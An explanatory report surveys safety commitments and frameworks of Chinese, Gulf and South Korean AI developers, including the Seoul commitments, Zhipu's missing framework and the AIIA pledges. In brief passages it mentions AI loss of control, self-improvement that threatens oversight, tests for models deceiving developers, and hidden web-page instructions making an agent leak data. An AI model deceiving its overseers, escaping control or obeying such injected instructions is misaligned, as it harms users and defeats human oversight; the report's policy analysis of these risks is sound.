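# Safety commitments and frameworks of AI developers in China, the Gulf, South Korea and other non-Western countries

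## What a frontier safety framework is and who has promised one

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which severe risks it tests its models for, which test results will make it act, and what it will do. These documents cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. METR, an American research organisation that measures what AI models can do, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such document that September, and OpenAI followed with a trial version by the end of the year. By August 2024 METR had only three to compare.

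By then the idea had spread beyond the companies that started it. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen AI developers had each agreed to publish a framework, and four more joined by February 2025. Seven of the twenty are headquartered in China, the United Arab Emirates or South Korea.

### From a test result to an action

A frontier safety framework supplements the general policies that many developers have for a broad range of AI risks. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes the risks that the Forum's members, the large American developers, think warrant such a framework. The model must add danger beyond what search engines and other existing tools already offer. The harm must be very large, in lives or in tens of billions of dollars, and there must be a credible path to it,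 even if an unlikely one. The harm must also be able to happen too fast to correct, or be impossible to undo. In practice, this leaves chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously in ways people did not intend.

A company testing a nearly finished model for biological weapons risks may want to know whether it would help someone with a little scientific training make a known pathogen. One way to find out is an uplift trial, in which novices attempt the planning work, some with the model and some without, and testers compare the results. Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and also measured how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

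Suppose the novices with the model do much better. That result obliges the company to act only if it has fixed a capability threshold in advance, which is a level of dangerous ability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces the wording of several thresholds, including those in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biology at the point where a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. If the trial shows that the new model has crossed that line, OpenAI's framework requires it to hold back the release until safeguards have made the risk small enough, and to tighten security while work on the model continues. The higher "Critical" threshold applies to a model that could help an expert develop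 a dangerous new agent or could run the whole production process without a person. At that level OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

For its "High" threshold, OpenAI measures the help a novice gets from a model against what the same novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a new model can cross the threshold even if rival models already on the market give novices just as much help. The baseline determines only whether a model has crossed the threshold, not how strict its safeguards must be. The alternative is to measure only the risk a new model adds to what is already on the market. The Frontier Model Forum sees problems with both approaches. A fixed baseline may handicap careful companies while others press ahead, and a moving one can lead to "risk creep", in which each release is only slightly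 riskier than the last. The Forum's members have not settled on one approach.

The weak point of this process is that it relies on the judgement of OpenAI's own staff, who decide whether the help was "meaningful" and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Tests can also be falsely reassuring, since a model may look harmless because the testers did not try hard enough to bring out what it can do.

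METR compared twelve companies' published frameworks against nine common elements and found uneven coverage. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the document. Eleven commit to protecting the model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone would need to copy to run the model themselves. Nine give conditions for stopping a release, eight give conditions for stopping development, and seven promise to draw out a model's full capabilities when they test it. Nine set capability thresholds, which the biological example depends on. By METR's reading, Naver of South Korea is one of the three companies without such thresholds, while G42 of the United Arab Emirates has all nine elements.

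A framework can include all of these elements and still lack substance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found a median score of about 18 per cent.

### The Seoul commitments

The promise made in Seoul is formally called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI policy documents, contains a short preamble and eight numbered paragraphs. In the first paragraph, signatories promise to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. In the second, they promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they chose those thresholds, and monitor how close each model comes to them. In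 the third and fourth, they promise to describe how they will keep risk below the thresholds and what process they will follow if a model reaches a threshold.

The fourth paragraph also contains the document's most demanding commitment. If a company cannot find any mitigation that keeps the risk below its threshold, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Read literally, this covers training as well as release.

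The remaining paragraphs are less strict. Companies agree to keep improving their methods, to assign staff and resources to the work, to be open with the public about what they have done, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks. They may withhold information whose release would increase risk, and commercially sensitive information where the harm from disclosure would outweigh the benefit to society. The preamble commits companies to publish a framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris in February 2025.

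Each company chooses its own thresholds. It may define them by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to check whether a model has breached them. Governments have a limited role. Companies should take input on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and share with those actors the details they keep from the public. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so under the same commitment Anthropic might consult the US government, while the Chinese developer Zhipu might consult the government in Beijing.

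The commitments are voluntary. They include no inspector, penalty or procedure for removing a company that ignores them, and a signatory that changes its approach need only tell the public what changed and why. Some of the same duties have since become law in certain places. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Signing the Seoul commitments does not make a company subject to that law.

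### Who signed, and who has published

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen original signatories. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that the British government had added four companies to the list, two of them Chinese (MiniMax and 01.AI). The table shows all twenty signatories alongside what METR recorded in its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* in December 2025.

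| Signatory | Home | On the list | Framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | China | May 2024 | None |
| MiniMax | China | February 2025 | None |
| 01.AI | China | February 2025 | None |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | Published |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | None |
| Naver | South Korea | May 2024 | Published |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | May 2024 | On-device AI only |
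| Amazon | United States | May 2024 | Published |
| Anthropic | United States | May 2024 | Published |
| Google | United States | May 2024 | Published |
| IBM | United States | May 2024 | Summary of existing governance only |
| Inflection AI | United States | May 2024 | None |
| Meta | United States | May 2024 | Published |
| Microsoft | United States | May 2024 | Published |
| OpenAI | United States | May 2024 | Published |
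| xAI | United States | May 2024 | Published |
| Magic | United States | February 2025 | Published |
| Nvidia | United States | February 2025 | Published |
| Cohere | Canada | May 2024 | Published |
| Mistral AI | France | May 2024 | None |

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. They included ten of the thirteen from North America and Europe, but only two of the seven from China, the Gulf and South Korea (Naver and G42). None of the three Chinese signatories had published one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the same tally and points out that the failure is not peculiar to China, since Mistral, Inflection and IBM had not published frameworks either.

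Little had changed by mid-2026. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, covers evidence collected up to 3 June. It found no published framework at Mistral or at Zhipu, which now uses the name Z.ai abroad. It also found none at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, two large Chinese developers that never signed the Seoul commitments. The index grades only nine companies, which do not include MiniMax, 01.AI or the Technology Innovation Institute. A new framework from one of those three could therefore have raised the total above twelve by December 2026 without appearing in the index.

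Counting frameworks also doesn't show how their contents change. By late 2026 Anthropic had gone through nine versions of its policy, five of them since February, according to METR's *Published company policies*. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. These companies count as having complied with the Seoul commitments, yet they have retreated from the most demanding one. The American frameworks are therefore a changing standard for judging Asian developers.

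### The Chinese bodies behind the rules and pledges

In China, most of the activity around AI safety runs through a handful of state bodies whose names are easy to confuse.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the country's binding rules on generative AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the technology sector and has a think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT tests models and plays a central part in writing standards and organising company pledges (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #24*). It also guides the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), the trade body that published the AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed them, including DeepSeek, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the commitments' wording closely resembles the Seoul text.

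TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes the AI Safety Governance Framework under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration. The third edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out in September 2026. Despite its name, the framework is guidance for a whole industry, not one company's plan for its own models. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs sees the yearly updates as the regulator's way of keeping its influence without issuing new binding law.

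Unlike the others, Concordia AI is not part of the state. It is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, publishes an English newsletter and a yearly report, and runs its own tests of models. It also wrote a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Much of the English-language evidence about Chinese AI safety comes through Concordia AI, so it both reports on this small field and takes part in it.

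When TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, became its chair and Wei Kai of CAICT became one of its vice-chairs, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

### How close Chinese models are to the frontier

All of this matters more because Chinese developers are only months behind the frontier. Their strongest models are mostly open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days an open-weight model takes to reach a score that the best proprietary model had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model released that week. Earlier in the year, a joint American and British evaluation rated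 the previous Kimi model, Kimi K3, roughly equal to American frontier models from about six months before, according to Lawfare. The two estimates cover different models and use different measures, so three to six months is a reasonable range.

A company three months behind could argue that the Seoul text does not cover its models, because the duties apply only to frontier AI, defined as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". But that reading would also exempt most of the American signatories, since only one or two companies hold the lead at any moment, and ten North American companies published frameworks whether or not they were in the lead.

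For Moonshot the question does not even arise, because the company did not sign in Seoul.

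## Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI as signatories of the Seoul commitments

None of the three Chinese signatories is known to have published the safety framework it promised. Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models. MiniMax is based in Shanghai, and 01.AI is a Beijing start-up led by Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China. Nearly all the evidence on their safety work concerns Zhipu, partly because it has answered outsiders' questions.

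### How they came to sign

Zhipu signed the commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit. Its signature was a large part of why the announcement was news. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) named Zhipu and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute before the American companies that had joined.

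In the same press release, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, brings a "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety", and he called for measures to align AI systems with human values. He did not mention thresholds, severe risks or the framework that his company had just agreed to write. Most of the other executives' statements were just as general.

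Zhipu had gone further than its own government. China attended the summit but was not among the countries that agreed there to build a network of national AI safety institutes, according to *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. China was also not a member when the network first met, in San Francisco that November. The analysis lists several possible reasons, including bureaucratic friction, deliberate exclusion by the organisers and fear of an embarrassing refusal, but does not choose between them.

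MiniMax and 01.AI joined just before the Paris summit, as China was presenting its counterpart to the AI safety institutes. This was a consortium of existing research bodies, with a launch event in Paris. The timing may be a coincidence. 01.AI was an odd signatory to a pledge about frontier models, since its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, had said a month earlier that the company would stop training the largest models.

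### What they owed and what exists

The most concrete commitment was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Zhipu had almost nine months to write one. MiniMax and 01.AI had three days, so it would be unfair to hold them to that deadline. They are better compared with Magic and Nvidia, the two American companies that joined at the same time, both of which have published frameworks. By December 2026, 22 months had passed since MiniMax and 01.AI signed, and 30 since Zhipu did.

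*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, first released in November 2025 by six researchers at Chinese, British and American universities, found that eight of the twenty signatories had no framework. The version they presented in June 2026 gives the same figure. The number would be six if the narrower documents published by IBM and Samsung counted as frameworks. Eight still appears to be correct, although the latest tally for MiniMax and 01.AI is METR's from December 2025.

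A November 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists Zhipu's safety framework as published, with implementation in progress. The following month, however, METR listed Zhipu among the companies with no framework, and Zhipu told the institute in 2026 that it had not published one. The 2025 entry was probably a mistake or a generous interpretation of something internal.

Zhipu's answers to the institute's 2026 survey are the fullest account of what it has instead of a safety framework. It chose the option "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The "yet" is the survey's wording and shouldn't be read as a promise to publish one. Zhipu also said that it has an internal plan for keeping AGI controllable, but that it has not released the plan because the field is moving quickly and the solutions are still uncertain.

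Under the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to assign people to safety work. Zhipu reported a "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff. The survey asked companies to separate the safety of current products from research on future risks, but Zhipu described only product work, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and building classifiers that catch harmful requests.

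Signatories also promised to explain how outsiders, if any, take part in assessing their models. Zhipu said it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing its flagship model. That answer arguably satisfies the transparency clause, which doesn't require companies to involve outsiders. However, the other four companies that answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had all brought in outside testers.

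Zhipu's best answers were about emergencies. It said it could roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours and quickly restrict particular abilities, and that it had tested both within the past year. It also reported a live drill, a written response plan with a named commander, and round-the-clock contacts in government agencies. The only evidence for these measures is Zhipu's own account. They would help only once something had gone wrong, so they cannot replace a framework.

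The institute's reviewers gave Zhipu a D- for safety frameworks and an F for risk assessment. They attributed its rating more to China's regulatory environment than to the company's own initiative. One of the seven reviewers was Yi Zeng, a Beijing researcher who had welcomed the commitments in the 2024 British press release and urged action to follow. Publishing a framework does not guarantee a high grade, since xAI has published one and got only a D for safety frameworks.

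Zhipu came closest to the spirit of the commitments in August 2026, when it delayed releasing the downloadable weights of its GLM-5.3 model on safety grounds. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay. Zhipu has published no thresholds, however, so outsiders cannot tell what finding would have made it withhold the weights permanently. The safeguards it applied are also disputed. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that Anthropic was describing them as weak by the end of September.

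### What Zhipu's leaders say about severe risks

Zhipu's corporate communications hardly mention catastrophic risk, though its leaders talk about it more than most. In October 2025 Zhang Peng signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute, which was behind the letter, checked nine companies for signatures and found that Zhang was the only company leader who had signed, along with some staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

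In July 2026, Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, argued that security in AI comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). Beijing was then considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models, so he was partly arguing with his own government. His view is also in tension with the Seoul commitments, under which a company must be willing to withhold a model. A month after his remarks, Zhipu delayed the release of the GLM-5.3 weights.

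His other theme is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. On 17 September he described a small working example, which Lü (2026) covered in *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现*, a short item in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Zhipu had moved a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, onto Chinese-made chips in two weeks and raised its throughput 3.2 times, with an AI agent running on GLM-5.3 doing most of the work.

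Tang thought the speed-up mattered less than how his team had set up the task. They had given the agent layered checks so it could verify its own work at each stage. Real engineering tasks with checkable results are also what a developer most needs to train its next model, so every job the agent finishes can become training material for that model. Tang said that full recursive self-improvement was still far off, but that the model was already improving the system that serves it.

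By November he was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI and saying that it would transform research while creating new risks for human oversight, according to Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", as jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong that surveys how Chinese labs discuss the subject. jacquesthibs suspects that leaders of Chinese labs have come to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, and that this shapes how they think about risk. Zhang, who signed the October letter, is at least a partial exception.

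These remarks make Zhipu's lack of a framework more of a problem. OpenAI's framework has thresholds for AI self-improvement, and Anthropic's has had them for autonomous AI research. A similar Zhipu framework would have to state how much of its own development a model can take over before the company adds safeguards or stops. Tang has said publicly that this process has begun and that it threatens oversight, but Zhipu has not said at what point it would act.

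### Bad faith, or no staff and no demand

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI may have signed for the publicity, without ever intending to keep the commitments. Signing was free, there was no penalty for default, and it placed young Chinese companies beside Google and OpenAI. A more charitable explanation is that they lacked the staff to write a framework and that nobody in China was asking for one.

Of the sixteen signatories from China, North America and Europe, six have no framework, including all three Chinese companies. If nationality made no difference, the chance of all three being among the six without one would be 1 in 28 (20 of the 560 ways to pick three companies from sixteen). This suggests that being Chinese had something to do with it, but the sample is tiny and the companies differ in much more than nationality.

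The three Western companies that failed didn't all do so for the same reason either. Inflection seems to have lacked staff. Microsoft had hired away its chief executive and most of its team two months before its co-founder Reid Hoffman said, in the UK government's press release, that he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in Paris. IBM, which had plenty of staff, summarised its existing policies.

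Mistral comes closest to bad faith of any company on the list. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics", although the company signed the Seoul commitments, which are entirely about such risks. Mistral may have a private safety framework, since it has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires one. The case for accusing Zhipu of bad faith is weaker, because Zhipu answered the 2026 survey, which Mistral did not, and its chief executive has publicly endorsed stricter limits than those in the Seoul text.

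Lack of staff is not a convincing excuse for Zhipu, which runs emergency drills and has more than ten engineers working on product safety. It could write a safety framework of a few dozen pages, as Magic and Cohere did, though neither is a very large company. METR offers example drafts, including one for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier, and invites developers to ask for help. Lack of staff is a more plausible excuse for 01.AI, which had already stopped trying to build the largest models. There is too little evidence to judge whether it applies to MiniMax.

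The lack of domestic demand for safety frameworks explains more. Chinese regulators require developers to register public-facing models and assess them before release, but the assessments are mostly about content, and no rule requires a plan for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* proposes making a framework a condition of registration. The absence of a legal requirement can't be the full explanation, since American companies began publishing frameworks in 2023, two years before California required it. Those companies had competitors that had already published and researchers who publicly compared the results, while Chinese developers had little of either, at least until recently.

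That may be changing. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop its own goals and threaten human survival, as jacquesthibs reports, though some read the article as the journal's view and not as new policy. On 3 December DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul commitments, released its own risk policy. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop it. It sorts unreleased models into three tiers and requires an internal committee to approve the release of weights in the upper two. DeepSeek will not release a model if it judges the risk unacceptable.

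DeepSeek's tiers depend on how a model compares with the strongest current open-weight and frontier models, so the level of risk it accepts could creep up as those models advance. The conditions that Yicai describes also apply to release, not training, so they fall short of the strictest Seoul promise. Still, a Chinese developer committed to open weights has now published more of what the Seoul text asks for than any of the three Chinese companies that signed it, so Zhipu can no longer argue that such a document does not suit a Chinese open-weight company.

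## The Chinese industry commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, endorsed the AIIA's AI Safety Commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). This was DeepSeek's first safety promise, and it came almost two years before the company published its risk policy. The AIIA commitments cover far more of the Chinese industry than the Seoul commitments do, but they are less demanding.

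### A trade body close to the ministry

The AIIA had 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups when it held its annual meeting in February 2026, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), a summary from a European project that follows standard-setting in China. The alliance is close to the state. A former vice minister of industry and information technology chairs its strategic committee, and its secretary general, Yu Xiaohui, is also the president of CAICT, a state body. CAICT drafted the commitments and published them through the alliance, and companies signed them.

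AIIA pledges have shaped regulation before. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes how CAICT officials led AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020 that produced recommendations and a joint pledge on self-discipline. Regulators later built China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on that work. A company that signs an AIIA pledge therefore has some reason to treat it as an early draft of regulation, even though nobody can enforce the pledge.

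The seventeen original signatories were:

- **Model start-ups:** DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
- **Internet companies:** Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Tencent and Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud unit
- **Older AI companies:** iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm
- **Hardware, telecoms and security:** Huawei, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary and 360 Security

Five more had joined by July 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of the five is known for building frontier models. The most important company still missing from the 22 signatories in January 2026 was Moonshot, China's strongest open-weight developer, which had therefore signed neither pledge.

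Singer also reports that the people behind the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before that summit, so at least some of the seventeen probably had a chance to sign the stricter text and did not.

### The six commitments beside the Seoul text

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) are about a page long. The table shows each commitment next to the closest promise in the Seoul text, counting the good practices listed in that text's preamble.

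| AIIA commitment | Nearest Seoul commitment | What the AIIA text lacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety teams:** name a leader and a specialist team, set "realistic" risk baselines, manage risk from development to deployment, take appropriate measures when releasing open models | Assess risk throughout a model's life, set thresholds for intolerable risk, assign staff and resources | Thresholds, and any action tied to them |
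| **Testing:** red-team models before each release or update, and check large models' reasoning and their reliability in fields such as healthcare and law | Assess models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training; red-team for severe threats | Severe threats, testing during training |
| **Data:** detect tampering with training data, encrypt operational data, control access | None | Nothing; the AIIA goes further |
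| **Infrastructure:** monitor deployed hardware and software, run penetration tests, prepare for incidents | Invest in cybersecurity that protects unreleased model weights | Protection of weights |
| **Transparency:** disclose safety measures, capabilities, limits and potential risks | Publish a safety framework by a set date, report on its implementation, explain what part outsiders play in testing | The framework, the date and the outsiders |
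| **Research:** study risks in new applications such as agents and robots, and share the findings | Prioritise research on societal risks | Little |
| None | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risk cannot be kept below the threshold | The whole promise |

The largest gap is the absence of a promise to halt. It follows from the lack of thresholds, since a company cannot promise to stop at an intolerable result that it has not defined. The closest thing to a threshold in the AIIA text is the "risk baseline", which each company sets for itself. Chinese companies generally use "baseline" for a minimum standard that a product should meet, whereas a Seoul threshold is a level of danger that a model must not reach. Signatories don't have to publish their baselines, and the text does not specify what happens if a model falls short.

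A signatory to the AIIA commitments could arguably release a new model without breaking its promises even if its testers found that the model gives novices substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. The company would need a safety team, a round of red-teaming, a written process for handling risks and some notice to the public, which it could give in its service agreement. A company that had kept its Seoul promises would have to hold the same model back unless its safeguards worked.

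The AIIA signatories promise to red-team their models before every release or update, which means having specialists attack a model to bring out harmful behaviour. This is stricter than the Seoul text, which hedges on timing. But for large models the signatories agree to concentrate on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, which are the concerns of a bank or hospital deciding whether to buy a model. The list does not include weapons or cyberattacks, so a signatory could test a model thoroughly as a legal assistant without ever asking it about pathogens.

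The omission of thresholds looks deliberate, because CAICT knew how American companies used them. When it asked signatories for details of their safety work in early 2025, it pointed them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the documents that did most to establish capability thresholds. Singer argues that Beijing wanted to show support for AI after treating technology companies harshly during the pandemic years, and that red lines might have looked like overregulation. This is plausible, but it is an inference from the political mood, and the drafters have not said so.

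CAICT's later summary of the Seoul commitments also omits thresholds. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a January report on AI safety governance, CAICT writes that the Seoul signatories promise to complete specified tests before release. A Chinese reader who relied on that line would think the Seoul and December 2024 pledges were almost the same.

The AIIA text is better than the Seoul text in some respects. It applies to AI models in general, so a company cannot escape it by arguing that its models are a few months behind the frontier. It also covers data poisoning (planting bad material in a model's training data) and leaks of users' private information. Unlike the Seoul text, it treats open models separately, though signatories commit only to "appropriate" safety measures for them. This vagueness matters because most signatories with strong models release their weights.

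Loss of control appears once, in the research commitment. Signatories agree to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and robots. The commitment places no condition on releasing a model found to have such elements.

### What the signatories disclosed

CAICT followed up by asking signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on matters such as the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they use for safety tests. In July, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices, which CAICT listed on a public website under the six commitments. The practices covered topics including team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

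Eighteen out of 22 is a good response rate. If all 18 were signatories, at least 13 of them were among the original 17, since only five companies had joined later. The Seoul signatories did worse, but they had to write frameworks, which is much harder than sending CAICT a description of a safety team.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue on that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai, described the disclosures as brief summaries that were "relatively generic" and gave little insight into what any individual company did. If 18 companies had each reported one practice for each of the six commitments, there would have been 108 entries, not 43. CAICT may have merged similar answers, which would explain the shortfall but would also make it harder to hold any one company to what it had reported.

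CAICT's January 2026 report gives the totals without naming the 18 companies, but elsewhere it describes the work of several signatories. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI safety risks. iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and tests it for weaknesses such as unauthorised access. A Tencent laboratory has built a tool that looks for vulnerabilities in 30 kinds of AI software component, and Ant Group filters what its financial assistant tells customers. These measures are useful and fit the commitments on safety teams, infrastructure and data fairly well.

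The CAICT report's earlier examples are Chinese, but its examples for severe risks are foreign. It cites OpenAI when it recommends that companies decide how much frontier risk they will accept. For tests of whether a model is deceiving its developers, it cites work by Anthropic, OpenAI and the British group Apollo Research. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile all helped with the report and could have supplied their own examples, so either they had none or they preferred not to publish them.

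Nobody had checked the disclosures either. In January 2026 CAICT still described verification as a future step, which the industry could achieve through controlled trials and work with third parties. It said one purpose of this testing was to ensure that companies' disclosures are true.

Visitors to the World AI Conference in July 2026 heard little to suggest that the pledge had changed companies' priorities. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin reports that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority of their own, and that loss of control hardly figures in their plans. Several developers argued that American chip restrictions made things worse by leaving them less computing power for testing. Paul Triolo, who also attended, was more impressed, but mainly by the research institutes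 that evaluate models. Both accounts rest on conversations at one event, and companies that want export controls lifted have a reason to blame them.

### Did DeepSeek decline to sign a second round?

At the 2025 conference, on 26 July, Yu Xiaohui of CAICT and representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and another government think tank released a second document, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is the consortium of research bodies that China presented in Paris that February.

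The document has "framework" in its title but is a list of seven commitments. The first five are the same as in December 2024, apart from small changes of wording. The sixth, on research, changed most. Signatories would now also work to prevent the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", which moves the text a little closer to the Seoul commitments. But the new version does not define those scenarios, and it drops the references to agents, robots and uncontrollable elements, so it no longer mentions loss of control. The seventh commitment is new and concerns international cooperation, including sharing experience of how to identify and control risks.

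The vagueness is odd, because Yu himself warned at the same session that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the text does not mention these dangers.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), a commentary on CnAISDA, treats the new document as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent". If that is right, DeepSeek, then the leading Chinese developer, backed away from its promises after seven months. On a rival account, the document was only the AIIA's plan for follow-up work, so companies had nothing to sign yet, and DeepSeek had just shown good faith by disclosing how it was carrying out the original commitments.

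The published record supports the rival account on the main point. CnAISDA's members, which are universities, laboratories and think tanks, launched the 2025 document in their own name. The published text lists no company signatories, so DeepSeek's absence does not distinguish it from other companies. CAICT's January 2026 report gives a figure of 22 signatories for the December 2024 commitments and no figure for the 2025 document. Nothing in these documents suggests that CAICT privately invited companies to sign and that some refused, though this is possible.

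The commitments are pledges phrased as a code of conduct, not a list of future tasks as the rival account claims. The tasks are in the accompanying statement, in which CAICT promises to work with the signatories on further disclosures and on testing and verification. On the question of DeepSeek's good faith, CAICT's report does not confirm that the company was among the 18 that made disclosures. It probably was, since at most four of the original 17 signatories can have made no disclosure.

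The episode is weak evidence about DeepSeek in either direction. It is stronger evidence about the pledge. The sponsors revised the text without asking the companies bound by the old version to publicly accept the new one, so signatories can reasonably wonder which version they are supposed to follow.

### The agent pledges of 2026

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of agent safety commitments led by the AIIA, according to Concordia AI's account of China's response to OpenClaw, an agent that spread rapidly there that winter. Concordia AI does not name the companies or give the terms, so it's hard to judge whether they promised anything more specific about agents than in 2024. The group is smaller than the 17 that signed in 2024, but that need not mean that anyone refused, since not all of those 17 build agents.

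On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions of OpenClaw carried relatively high security risks. In March other agencies warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data. The AIIA then collected good practices from the cloud companies that host such agents and ran security tests. This is a more practical way to influence behaviour than collecting general statements, because a few cloud providers can protect many users.

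More pledges seem likely. At the AIIA's meeting on 3 February, Yu listed stronger industry self-discipline among the alliance's five priorities for the year, and a ministry official also called for it. In July 2026 the China Internet Association, a separate industry group, released a pact on how agents collect and use personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcano Engine were among its 31 first signatories. Tencent and Baidu also signed a pact on mini-programs, the small apps that run inside larger ones, so each had joined at least three voluntary pledges in under two years. Neither the agent pact nor the mini-program pact addresses severe risks.

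### ByteDance's data and safety department

The commitment to set up a safety team should be the easiest to check from outside, since companies cannot easily hide a new department. ByteDance signed through Volcano Engine, and in August 2026 news came out that it had created a top-level department for AI data and safety. The department has the same rank as Seed, which develops ByteDance's models, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive who oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming, heads the new department.

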